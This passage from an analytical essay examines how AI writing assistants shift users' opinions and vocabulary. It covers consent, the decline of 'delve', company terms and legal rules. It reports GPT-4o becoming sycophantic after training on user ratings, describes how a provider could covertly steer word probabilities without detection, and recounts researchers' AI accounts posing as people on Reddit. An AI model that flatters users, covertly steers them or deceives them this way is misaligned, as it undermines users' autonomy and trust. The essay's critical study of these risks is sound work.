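But Qin and colleagues measured ideas rather than opinions, and a first draft helps only writers who go back to it. Röttger and colleagues' participants had set out their views before they saw the AI paragraph, and most still left it unedited. The people who wrote about the death penalty and fracking had also stated their opinions weeks earlier, though only as survey answers, and those opinions still shifted.

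### Knowledge of an influence and the power to resist it

If a user believes an accurate warning but it does not protect her from the influence it describes, whether she can still give informed consent depends on whether consent requires being able to resist the influence or only knowing about it.

A patient who agrees to take a sedative can't resist its effect, even if she knows it will make her drowsy. Her consent is still valid if she knows roughly what the drug will do and is free to refuse it. Consent therefore requires the ability to refuse beforehand, but it doesn't generally require the ability to resist an effect once it has begun.

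By this standard, people may still be able to consent to biased suggestions even though warnings do not stop those suggestions from influencing them. A writer could know that her assistant will probably move her opinions slightly towards the view its suggestions favour, and decide that faster drafting is worth it.

The patient, however, expects the sedative to work on her. If she listened to the doctor's explanation but believed that sedatives only affect other people, she would have received the information without understanding it. Many users may be in this position, since people readily deny that an assistant has influenced them. Researchers could check by warning writers and then asking them to predict how far their own opinions will move. A writer who predicts the shift fairly accurately and goes ahead is like the patient who knows what to expect, while one who predicts no change has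 not understood what the warning means for her. Millum and Bromwich might still accept her consent, since they require much less understanding, but only if the provider had not withheld what it knew. A company that had planted an opinion in its assistant would therefore have to tell users, even if telling them did not protect them from its influence.

Sedation also wears off. Until it does, hospitals don't ask the patient to sign contracts, and they make sure somebody else drives her home. A writer may vote, or decide whether to keep using the assistant, based on opinions the assistant has already changed. Withdrawing her consent would not necessarily change them back. People who learned about the bias right after writing could have refused further suggestions, but their opinions had still shifted.

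A writer can take precautions that don't depend on resisting the influence as it happens. She can note her opinion and main reasons before she opens the assistant, and reread them before she acts on what she has written. She also needs to be able to turn the suggestions off, as a patient can refuse a sedative. In Bhat and colleagues' study, a trained writer whose text editor kept offering suggestions tried to type too fast for the assistant to interrupt.

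## Observed changes in everyday language, including among people who never agreed

Writing down an opinion beforehand or turning off suggestions can protect only people who use an assistant. People who don't use one still read AI-generated wording on web pages and in colleagues' emails, and may hear it from people who have picked it up. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this wording is on the web and whether it has entered speech.

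### AI-written text on the web

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots dating from January 2021 to July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or editing.

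In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 per cent of pages reached that score. Many of the others were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, 35 per cent did. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a date in their code, so the higher figure comes from 1,500 pages at most, and dated pages may not be typical of the web.

The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. Such errors could explain only a small part of the 9.4 per cent flagged at .com addresses in early 2026, but much of the roughly 1 per cent flagged at .edu and .gov addresses.

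A second Pangram detector agreed with the first on 96 per cent of pages, but the two would have agreed on about 90 per cent by chance because both classed most pages as human. Pew Research Center therefore treats the overall trend as more reliable than the classification of any one page.

Between 2023 and 2026, words typical of AI more than doubled in frequency on recently published pages, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. These counts include pages that models wrote, so they show what readers may encounter, but not whether people have changed how they write. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words GPT-4.1 overuses have become more common in news text while matched comparison words have not, but this finding has the same limitation because the journalists may have used a model.

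### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people themselves have changed, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, enlarged in July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. To exclude scripted material, they kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. They also trained software to recognise spontaneous speech from its hesitations, fillers and self-corrections, and it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

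The researchers identified ChatGPT's favourite words by having GPT models polish texts that people had written, then comparing the two versions. "Delve" came top. If people said "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that alone would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, because words come in and out of fashion anyway. The researchers had to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They used a technique called the synthetic-control method:

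1. They collected words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They left out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who says "delve" more may say "explore" less.
2. From these, they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path to that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
3. They calculated a weighted average of the 100 words, with the weights set so that the average tracked "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
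4. They continued the average past the release and measured how far the actual use of "delve" departed from it.
5. They repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead.

The departure was larger for "delve" than for any of the 100 comparison words, relative to how well the average had fitted before ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT had made no difference, "delve" would have had about a 1 in 101 chance of ranking first.

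In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44 per cent higher than predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. It was about 30 per cent higher than predicted in business and education podcasts, but only 9 per cent higher in a sample covering all categories, and 7 per cent lower in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became less common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no such acceleration.

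The causal claim depends on ChatGPT not having affected the comparison words, which Yakura and colleagues accept they cannot guarantee. But any other explanation would have to account for why speakers took up so many of the words ChatGPT favours just after its release.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, are more cautious about the cause. They analysed 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Twenty AI-associated words became about 23 per cent more common, while their synonyms rose by only about 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. They point out that they have no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and that many of the words were already becoming more common. Use of "align" may also have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with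 human values.

Their estimate for "delve" was a 47 per cent rise, close to the 44 per cent in the larger study, but it was not statistically significant because it came from only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after. The two estimates are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. Lex Fridman's show also supplied 31 per cent of the later words but only 21 per cent of the earlier ones, so some of the changes may reflect the habits of its host and guests.

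### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. In a game, 496 people had to pick out a picture from a chatbot's description and then describe it aloud. The researchers told the chatbot to use only one word from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", and randomly chose which word each participant would see.

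During the game, people used a word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures for a future human player. The difference remained large, at 58 per cent compared with 23 per cent. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 people had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary.

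Three minutes is too short for the experiment to show whether anyone was still saying "mug" the next day. People also adopt each other's words in conversation, to a similar degree according to Yakura and colleagues, so the chatbot may have no more influence than a person would.

Everyone in the game had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A chatbot's words reach people who never use one only if users pass them on. This probably happens, since people readily copy one another, but neither podcast study recorded which speakers used ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues simulated the process and found that a single well-connected source could spread a word to people who had no contact with that source. Nobody has yet traced a real word from a user to a non-user.

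### Whether people took back "delve"

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024. By early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in the sample covering all categories. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that the word began to decline in preprint abstracts just after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified it as a word ChatGPT overuses. Anderson and colleagues report a similar "delve-pushback" in medical abstracts, and suggest that the word may have acquired a stigma.

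OpenAI's models also came to use "delve" less. When GPT-3.5 edited research abstracts, it multiplied the odds of the word appearing by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 reduced them to about 0.7 times the human level. People who were copying ChatGPT would therefore have said "delve" less without deciding to avoid it. This could explain why the word returned to its old level. It explains less well why use fell 35 per cent below that level, because speakers would have had to copy GPT-5 almost perfectly. Some speakers were probably avoiding the word.

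If so, people can reject a word once they associate it with AI, much as they invented "unalive" to get around social media filters. They have had less success rejecting words that attracted less attention. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predicted levels in podcasts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. In those papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

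Other changes are almost impossible for a reader to notice. Kosch and colleagues trained software to tell papers published before 2024 from later ones using only function words such as "of", "across" and "while". Given one paper from each period, it would pick the later one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a similar test around 2014. AI may not be the only reason, since some changes in style began before ChatGPT was available.

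A writer can also stop using "delve" and keep using AI. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) use a mathematical model of writers who decide how much of a text to leave to AI and how much effort to spend hiding it. They prove that the risk of detection can lead some writers to use AI more. Suppose a writer limits her use of AI because each extra paragraph brings another clumsy "delve", and removing them is too much trouble. If readers start to penalise the word, she has to remove it anyway, and then has less reason to limit her use. The decline of "delve" is therefore good evidence that people can control a word they have noticed, but not that they rely less on AI.

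### When a shared model reduces variety

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine mathematically what happens when many writers keep adapting to a language model's suggestions. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as how often a writer picks a favourable word over a neutral one. Each writer gradually moves towards a target:

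target = (1 − λ) × her own preferred style + λ × the model's style

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly she conforms. Suppose that two writers would naturally choose the favourable word 30 and 50 per cent of the time, that the model starts at 60 per cent, and that λ is 0.5 for both. The equations give these long-run results:

| System | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
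| No model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Shared model that never changes | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Shared model retrained on both writers' text | 35% | 45% | 10 points |
| Personal models retrained two-thirds on their own user's text and one-third on an equal mix of both writers' text | 32.5% | 47.5% | 15 points |
| Personal models retrained only on their own user's text | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

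Both shared models halve the difference between the writers. Retraining removes the model's original slant, because the retrained model learns only from the writers and settles at their average of 40 per cent. Real companies also use preference training, which could put a slant back at each retraining. Personal models preserve more variety the more they learn from their own user alone.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose how far to conform. Conforming makes a writer's text easier to read and more acceptable to reviewers, but takes her away from her own style and makes her less distinctive. Let *b* be the weight of the first benefit, *c* the cost of leaving her own style and θ the value of being distinctive. If everyone has the same weights and *b* is more than twice θ, then:

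level each writer chooses = (*b* − θ) ÷ (*b* − θ + *c*)

level best for the group = (*b* − 2θ) ÷ (*b* − 2θ + *c*)

The group's formula subtracts θ twice because each writer's distinctiveness also helps others stand out from her. With *b* = 3 and *c* = θ = 1, each writer conforms by two-thirds, but they would all be better off if everyone conformed by one-half. If nobody values distinctiveness, θ is zero and the level each writer chooses is also the level best for the group, so the convergence does no harm.

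The paper also concludes that people who refuse to conform are worse off when others do, with "no insulation in holding out". This conclusion assumes that writers' differences from the model are unrelated to one another. The conclusion fails in the two-word example, where a first writer who stays at 30 per cent stands out more when the second moves from 50 to 55. But her refusal does not stop the second writer from moving, so it can protect her own style but not the language they share.

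The model has been tested only in simulations, and the conference papers give it mixed support. Kosch and colleagues found that vocabulary became more varied, with one measure rising by 19 per cent. That measure covers only variety within each paper, however, and papers can all use a wider vocabulary while becoming more alike. A more direct test is to count four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. These became about a tenth more common between 2021 and 2025, but the rise began before ChatGPT, and in 2026 they returned to their earlier level. Published writing may therefore be less uniform than the experiments on edited texts suggest.

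### Consent to changes in a shared language

A colleague who picks up a user's phrases has not agreed to anything, no matter how many users have. Even if she refuses to use AI, she will still encounter its wording, because other people write most of what she reads.

Someone whose language changes without her agreement has not necessarily been wronged. "Touch base" spread from business and "dude" from youth culture without anyone asking permission. If every change in a language needed the consent of everyone who spoke it, one objector could block any new word. Individual consent is therefore the wrong test for a shared language. A bystander needs another reason to complain, such as that a few companies have too much influence over the language or that nobody can see what they are doing.

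Broadcasters, dictionary makers and advertisers have also influenced language without consent. Noah Webster helped make "color" the American spelling because he thought it was better. Chatbots supposedly differ in scale, in how few companies supply them, and in working through private conversation.

Scale is the weakest of these differences. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Bestvater and colleagues, but television reached nearly everyone. The speed of adoption is more unusual, since ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release.

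Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting, in which a few sources also reached many people. But a television network employed many writers with different habits, while for about 18 months most chatbot users used a single model, GPT-3.5. The market has since become more divided. A company can also change a habit across all its model's answers at once, as OpenAI did with "delve", whereas Webster had to persuade printers and schools.

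The strongest reason to treat chatbots differently from advertisements is that their conversations are private. Everyone who sees an advertisement sees the same words and knows that somebody is selling something, so critics can quote it and object. A chatbot's habits are spread across millions of separate answers, and users pass its words on under their own names. Researchers measured ChatGPT's preference for "delve" by comparing thousands of texts, which an ordinary user has little reason to do. It is less clear whether conversation makes the words more persuasive. The picture game had no group that only read the same descriptions, so it can't show whether talking to the chatbot mattered.

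People could still make collective decisions about their language, for example through the publishers, schools and professional bodies that already set writing standards. They would first need to know about a habit, and the companies are in the best position to measure it.

### What word counts leave open

Someone who describes a picture using "mug" instead of "cup" has changed her vocabulary without changing what she says about the picture. The same is probably true of most people who say "delve" instead of "explore". "Boast" is different, because "the town boasts two museums" sounds more admiring than "the town has two museums". But the podcast studies counted words and did not ask speakers for their opinions, so they can't show whether people who say "boast" more often have become more admiring.

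Words can also change meaning as they spread. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that words whose use had increased tended to become more general in meaning, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). A more general word may make a scientific claim less precise, unless the rest of the sentence supplies the detail.

The experiments on opinionated autocomplete found changes in opinion, but they used assistants set up to take a side. To connect this evidence with the evidence on vocabulary, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, recording their use of AI, their vocabulary and their views. Anderson and colleagues say that even establishing the cause of the changes in vocabulary would take a long study of this kind.

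Changes in word use could harm people even without changing how they think. Yakura and colleagues warn that people may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. Someone who learned the word twenty years ago and has never used a chatbot may now have to avoid it so that readers don't think a machine wrote her letter.

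## What users are told and what the law asks for

Unlike a bystander, someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude formally accepts the company's terms by doing so. She probably hasn't read them, since hardly anyone reads privacy notices either. A company would most naturally disclose what it knows about its model's wording in those terms.

### The terms people accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the text unchanged in October. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar to the *Terms of Use* in most respects.

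| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output may be wrong, and users must check that it is accurate and suits their purpose | Outputs may contain serious errors even if their detail makes them look accurate |
| Whose views | Output may not represent OpenAI's views | Outputs may be inconsistent with Anthropic's views |
| Studying the model | No reverse engineering or automated extraction of output | No reverse engineering, and no automated access without a developer key or permission |
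| Changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user | The service may change at any time without notice |
| Slant or altered meaning | No mention | No mention among its warnings about outputs |

Neither company warns users that the output may not reflect their own views, though both warn that it may not reflect the company's. The closest OpenAI's terms come is a requirement that users check that output is appropriate before sharing it, which covers their approval of each text but not of the model's tendencies behind it. OpenAI also tells users that other people may receive similar output, but does so to explain who owns the text.

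The rules on automated use make a model's tendencies harder to find. A user may ask for the same memo twenty times by hand, but she would break OpenAI's consumer terms if she wrote a script to collect 10,000 versions. Researchers can use the developer interface, which has its own terms, but their results may not apply to the chat window, where OpenAI adds its own system prompt.

Anthropic prints its limits on liability in capitals and says this is "to make sure that you see it". A company could show its model's measured effects on wording just as prominently.

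The two companies also set different ages for consent. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, while OpenAI accepts them from 13 with a parent's permission. That parent may never see the text the teenager uses.

Many users also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In a 2025 poll of American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, about 45 per cent thought that ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. That leaves at most about a third who could have known that it predicts words. This matters because users who don't know how the model works are less able to see how it affects their wording. Someone who thinks that "gamble" came from a database has little reason to ask for a second draft and see whether the word changes.

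### What companies publish about model behaviour

OpenAI gives much more detail in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. When it released the February 2025 version, OpenAI said that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models may adjust their default tone and style to suit the context without being asked, but that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. The company also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT.

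The choice between "change" and "reform" could fall under either default. A developer may see it as a matter of style, but the official responsible for the policy would probably see it as a judgement on her work. The promise doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only intentional slants delivered through system messages. OpenAI accepts that training can accidentally teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and describes the document as partly a target.

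OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, which groups its guidance under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgement in place of theirs. A model does this on a small scale when it deletes "perhaps" from a student's conclusion.

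Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also drops most of the detailed rules on style. Users therefore have fewer public standards to cite when they complain about a verbal habit, although the longer rules did not prevent the goblins. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also treated passages about loving humanity and being curious as style, when he thinks they matter far more.

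Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses scale more directly, warning that a model talking to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views. Like the Spec, it describes what the company is aiming for, so it tells users which tendencies the company does not want, but not which ones its current model has.

### The flattering GPT-4o

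In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT in a way its users had not agreed to and its staff did not foresee. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

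The usual tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI did not announce its GPT‑4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience at the time as 500 million people a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

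Each person who pressed the thumbs-up button approved one answer, but OpenAI used those ratings to train its model towards a tendency that nobody had approved. The company later called the release "the wrong call". User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for consent, even when a company follows them in good faith.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and it has partly kept that promise. Its *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's "Instant" models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. One made the model "more conversational", and another, less than three weeks later, made it "more measured and grounded in tone". The 3 March update reduced unnecessary caveats. If it also affected drafts, it could make writers seem surer than they are. None of the five entries includes a measurement or a known limitation.

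Users had little chance to refuse these changes. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models automatically. A model's wording can also depend on what the user pays. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an October 2026 entry about an update that made GPT-6 less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

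### Steering that outsiders cannot trace

OpenAI described the GPT-4o episode itself. If a company steered its model deliberately and kept quiet, outsiders would have trouble proving it, as Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows. The company would not need to retrain the model. It could add hidden instructions, control which documents the model retrieves, alter the network's internal state as it runs, or adjust the scores just before the system draws a word:

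new score = original score + λ × *s*

Here *s* measures how well a word serves the company's aim, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the company adds 0.5 to the score of "reform" in the new-policy example. The word becomes exactly as much more likely as it did when preference training raised its score by 0.5. Someone who collected thousands of memos would find the same word frequencies in both cases, so they could not tell which method had been used.

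Camargo proves that this holds in general. Choose any target probabilities for the next word, provided that they use only words the original model could have produced. A company can reach them exactly by adding this amount to each word's score:

adjustment = log(target probability ÷ original probability)

A different model could have the target probabilities without any adjustment, so the output alone cannot show which system produced it. Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem. ("Inference" here means running a trained model.)

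The same method can favour one way of framing a subject without adding anything false. In Camargo's example, a user asks about a regulation. One accurate answer focuses on consumer protection and accountability, and another on compliance costs and lost flexibility. If a company banned the second framing, testers could notice that it was missing, but if the company only made the first more likely, both would still appear. The company could also favour a paying advertiser's product, which Camargo calls "probability placement", or steer some users more strongly than others.

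Camargo does not show that any major provider does this for political or commercial ends. There is evidence that the tools exist and that companies have used related ones at scale. For example, SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for AI text, slightly changes word probabilities to leave a pattern that software can detect.

The proof also assumes that an outsider sees only the output. Published system prompts, word probabilities or a copy of the original model would narrow the possibilities. Timing might also help, because if a slant appeared overnight with no new model, investigators would suspect a change in the prompt or the scores. But a company can replace a model without saying so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

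The cause matters because it shows whose purposes a preference serves, and laws on manipulation often depend on that too.

### What the law reaches

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a high standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. But this is consent to the processing of personal data, and it is only one of six legal grounds for that processing. If a writer's notes identify her or a colleague, the regulation governs how the company handles those notes. It does not cover whether the resulting memo is more favourable than the notes were. Because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate, it could help a person about whom a model writes something false, but a model's preference for the word "reform" is not a false statement about anyone.

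Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company need not have intended it. But the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

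An unintended preference for the word "reform" would almost certainly not meet the legal threshold. Camargo points out that a tiny effect on each person could add up to a large one across millions, but doesn't claim that undisclosed steering automatically breaks the law. A violation would be much more plausible if somebody had secretly instructed an assistant to favour one side before an election and investigators could trace the instruction.

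The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act apply regardless of anyone's intentions. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking duty.

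The marking duty does not apply to tools that assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied "or the semantics thereof". European law therefore recognises that an edit can change meaning, but the consequence of such a change is a mark for software to detect. The writer receives no warning, and the mark does not show what changed.

Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is a sensible way to assign blame for errors, but review doesn't always prevent distortion. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers reviewed their AI paragraphs, and readers still got a distorted impression.

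Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) requires written consent for some uses of AI in therapy. The law bars AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed therapists use it for supporting tasks. If a therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose, she must first tell the patient in writing that she will use AI and why, and get written consent, which the patient can revoke. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent, so the usual way of agreeing to a chatbot's terms would not meet this requirement.

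Even this law would not cover a model's tendency to favor certain words. A patient who consents to AI-written session notes learns that the therapist uses a model and for what purpose. If the model regularly changes "worried" to "anxious", which sounds more like a diagnosis, both the patient and the therapist may be unaware of it.

Two other sets of rules offer models for disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for disclosure of paid relationships. Camargo suggests extending similar duties to chatbots that favour particular arguments or products, but does not claim that the current rules already cover every such case. The endorsement guides would not cover a chatbot's unintended tendency to favour something, because nobody has paid for it.

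### The Reddit experiment

Researchers face much stricter rules. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The team also had a model guess some users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to tailor its arguments. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit and many researchers condemned it, and the team decided not to publish its results.

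A company that gives people a persuasive chatbot doesn't need comparable permission from each of them. Part of this difference is easy to justify, because ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a machine and chose to, whereas the forum's members thought they were arguing with people. Inventing a survivor would have been wrong even with an ethics committee's approval.

The comparison is harder to dismiss for readers and A/B tests. Someone who reads an AI-assisted post may be no better informed than the forum's members were, although the post usually comes from a real person who holds roughly the view expressed. The users who received the flattering GPT-4o early were in an experiment in the ordinary sense, under terms that let the company develop and change its services.

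Companies should not necessarily need individual consent for every test. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy being imposed on everyone. If the rules were strict for tests but loose for releases, a company would have a reason to release an update without testing it. Users would then see the same wording without anyone having measured its effects.

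### Alternatives to individual consent

Companies could measure their models' main tendencies and publish the results. OpenAI already releases a set of tests for the Model Spec, but it covers as many rules as possible with a few examples each. It can catch a model that breaks a rule outright, but would miss a 60 per cent preference for favourable words, which shows only over many choices. The main objection to publishing such figures is that the company decides what to measure and has little reason to look for a slant that its users like; Röttger and colleagues' more faithful system was less popular. With five changes of tone in about four months, the figures would also go out of date quickly, although software could repeat the measurements before each update.

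Telling users about changes is comparatively easy. However, a company can only report changes it has noticed, and general warnings did not protect people from biased autocomplete. Notice is also of limited use to someone who cannot keep the old version. OpenAI gave paying users 30 days before it retired GPT-4.5 and 90 days before it retired o3, so they could postpone the change but not decline it. Even a short delay would help an organisation that wanted to compare the two versions on its own documents.

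A writing tool could show every edit, as word processors do with tracked changes. The student who wrote about self-driving cars would then have had a good chance of noticing that the model had swapped "benefits" and "drawbacks". Tracked changes don't help when the model drafts a memo from scratch, and in a heavy rewrite they would mark almost every word. Each edit may also look harmless on its own, so the tool would need to count edits over time. A writer might learn that in one month the tool had replaced neutral words with more favourable ones 40 times and done the reverse 12 times. Software would have to classify words as favourable or neutral to produce that count, and its classifications could also be slanted.

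Employers and schools could let people refuse an AI assistant without a penalty. European data protection authorities already doubt that employees can freely consent to most uses of their data, because refusing an employer is risky. Refusing an assistant can put people at a disadvantage even when nobody intends a penalty. Readers found AI-assisted paragraphs clearer, so a student who writes alone may get lower marks than classmates who use AI. A school could reduce this disadvantage by having everyone write some assignments without AI. Students who opt out would still read what their classmates write with AI.

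Outside auditors could test for tendencies that a company has missed or would rather not report. If they check a neutral tool for 200 slants, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect about ten false alarms. Automation largely solves this, because auditors can collect enough data to demand much stronger evidence than usual and still detect small slants. With 10,000 choices for each slant, the standard error is half a percentage point, so even a 52 per cent preference is four standard errors from neutral.

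Tracing a slant to its source would require access to the company's systems. Camargo proposes that secure hardware produce a signed record of which model, settings and adjustments were running, with a log of every change. This could show that a company ran the system it had declared, but not that the system was fair.

Someone would also have to decide what to compare the tool with. Assuming equal use of "change" and "reform" would simplify the calculation, but people writing about their own policies may choose "reform", the more favourable word, more than half the time. Camargo avoids the problem by having auditors measure whether a system consistently uses one framing more than another, without declaring either neutral. An auditor could then report that a tool uses "reform" 60 per cent of the time, and leave the writer, her employer or a regulator to decide whether that is too often.
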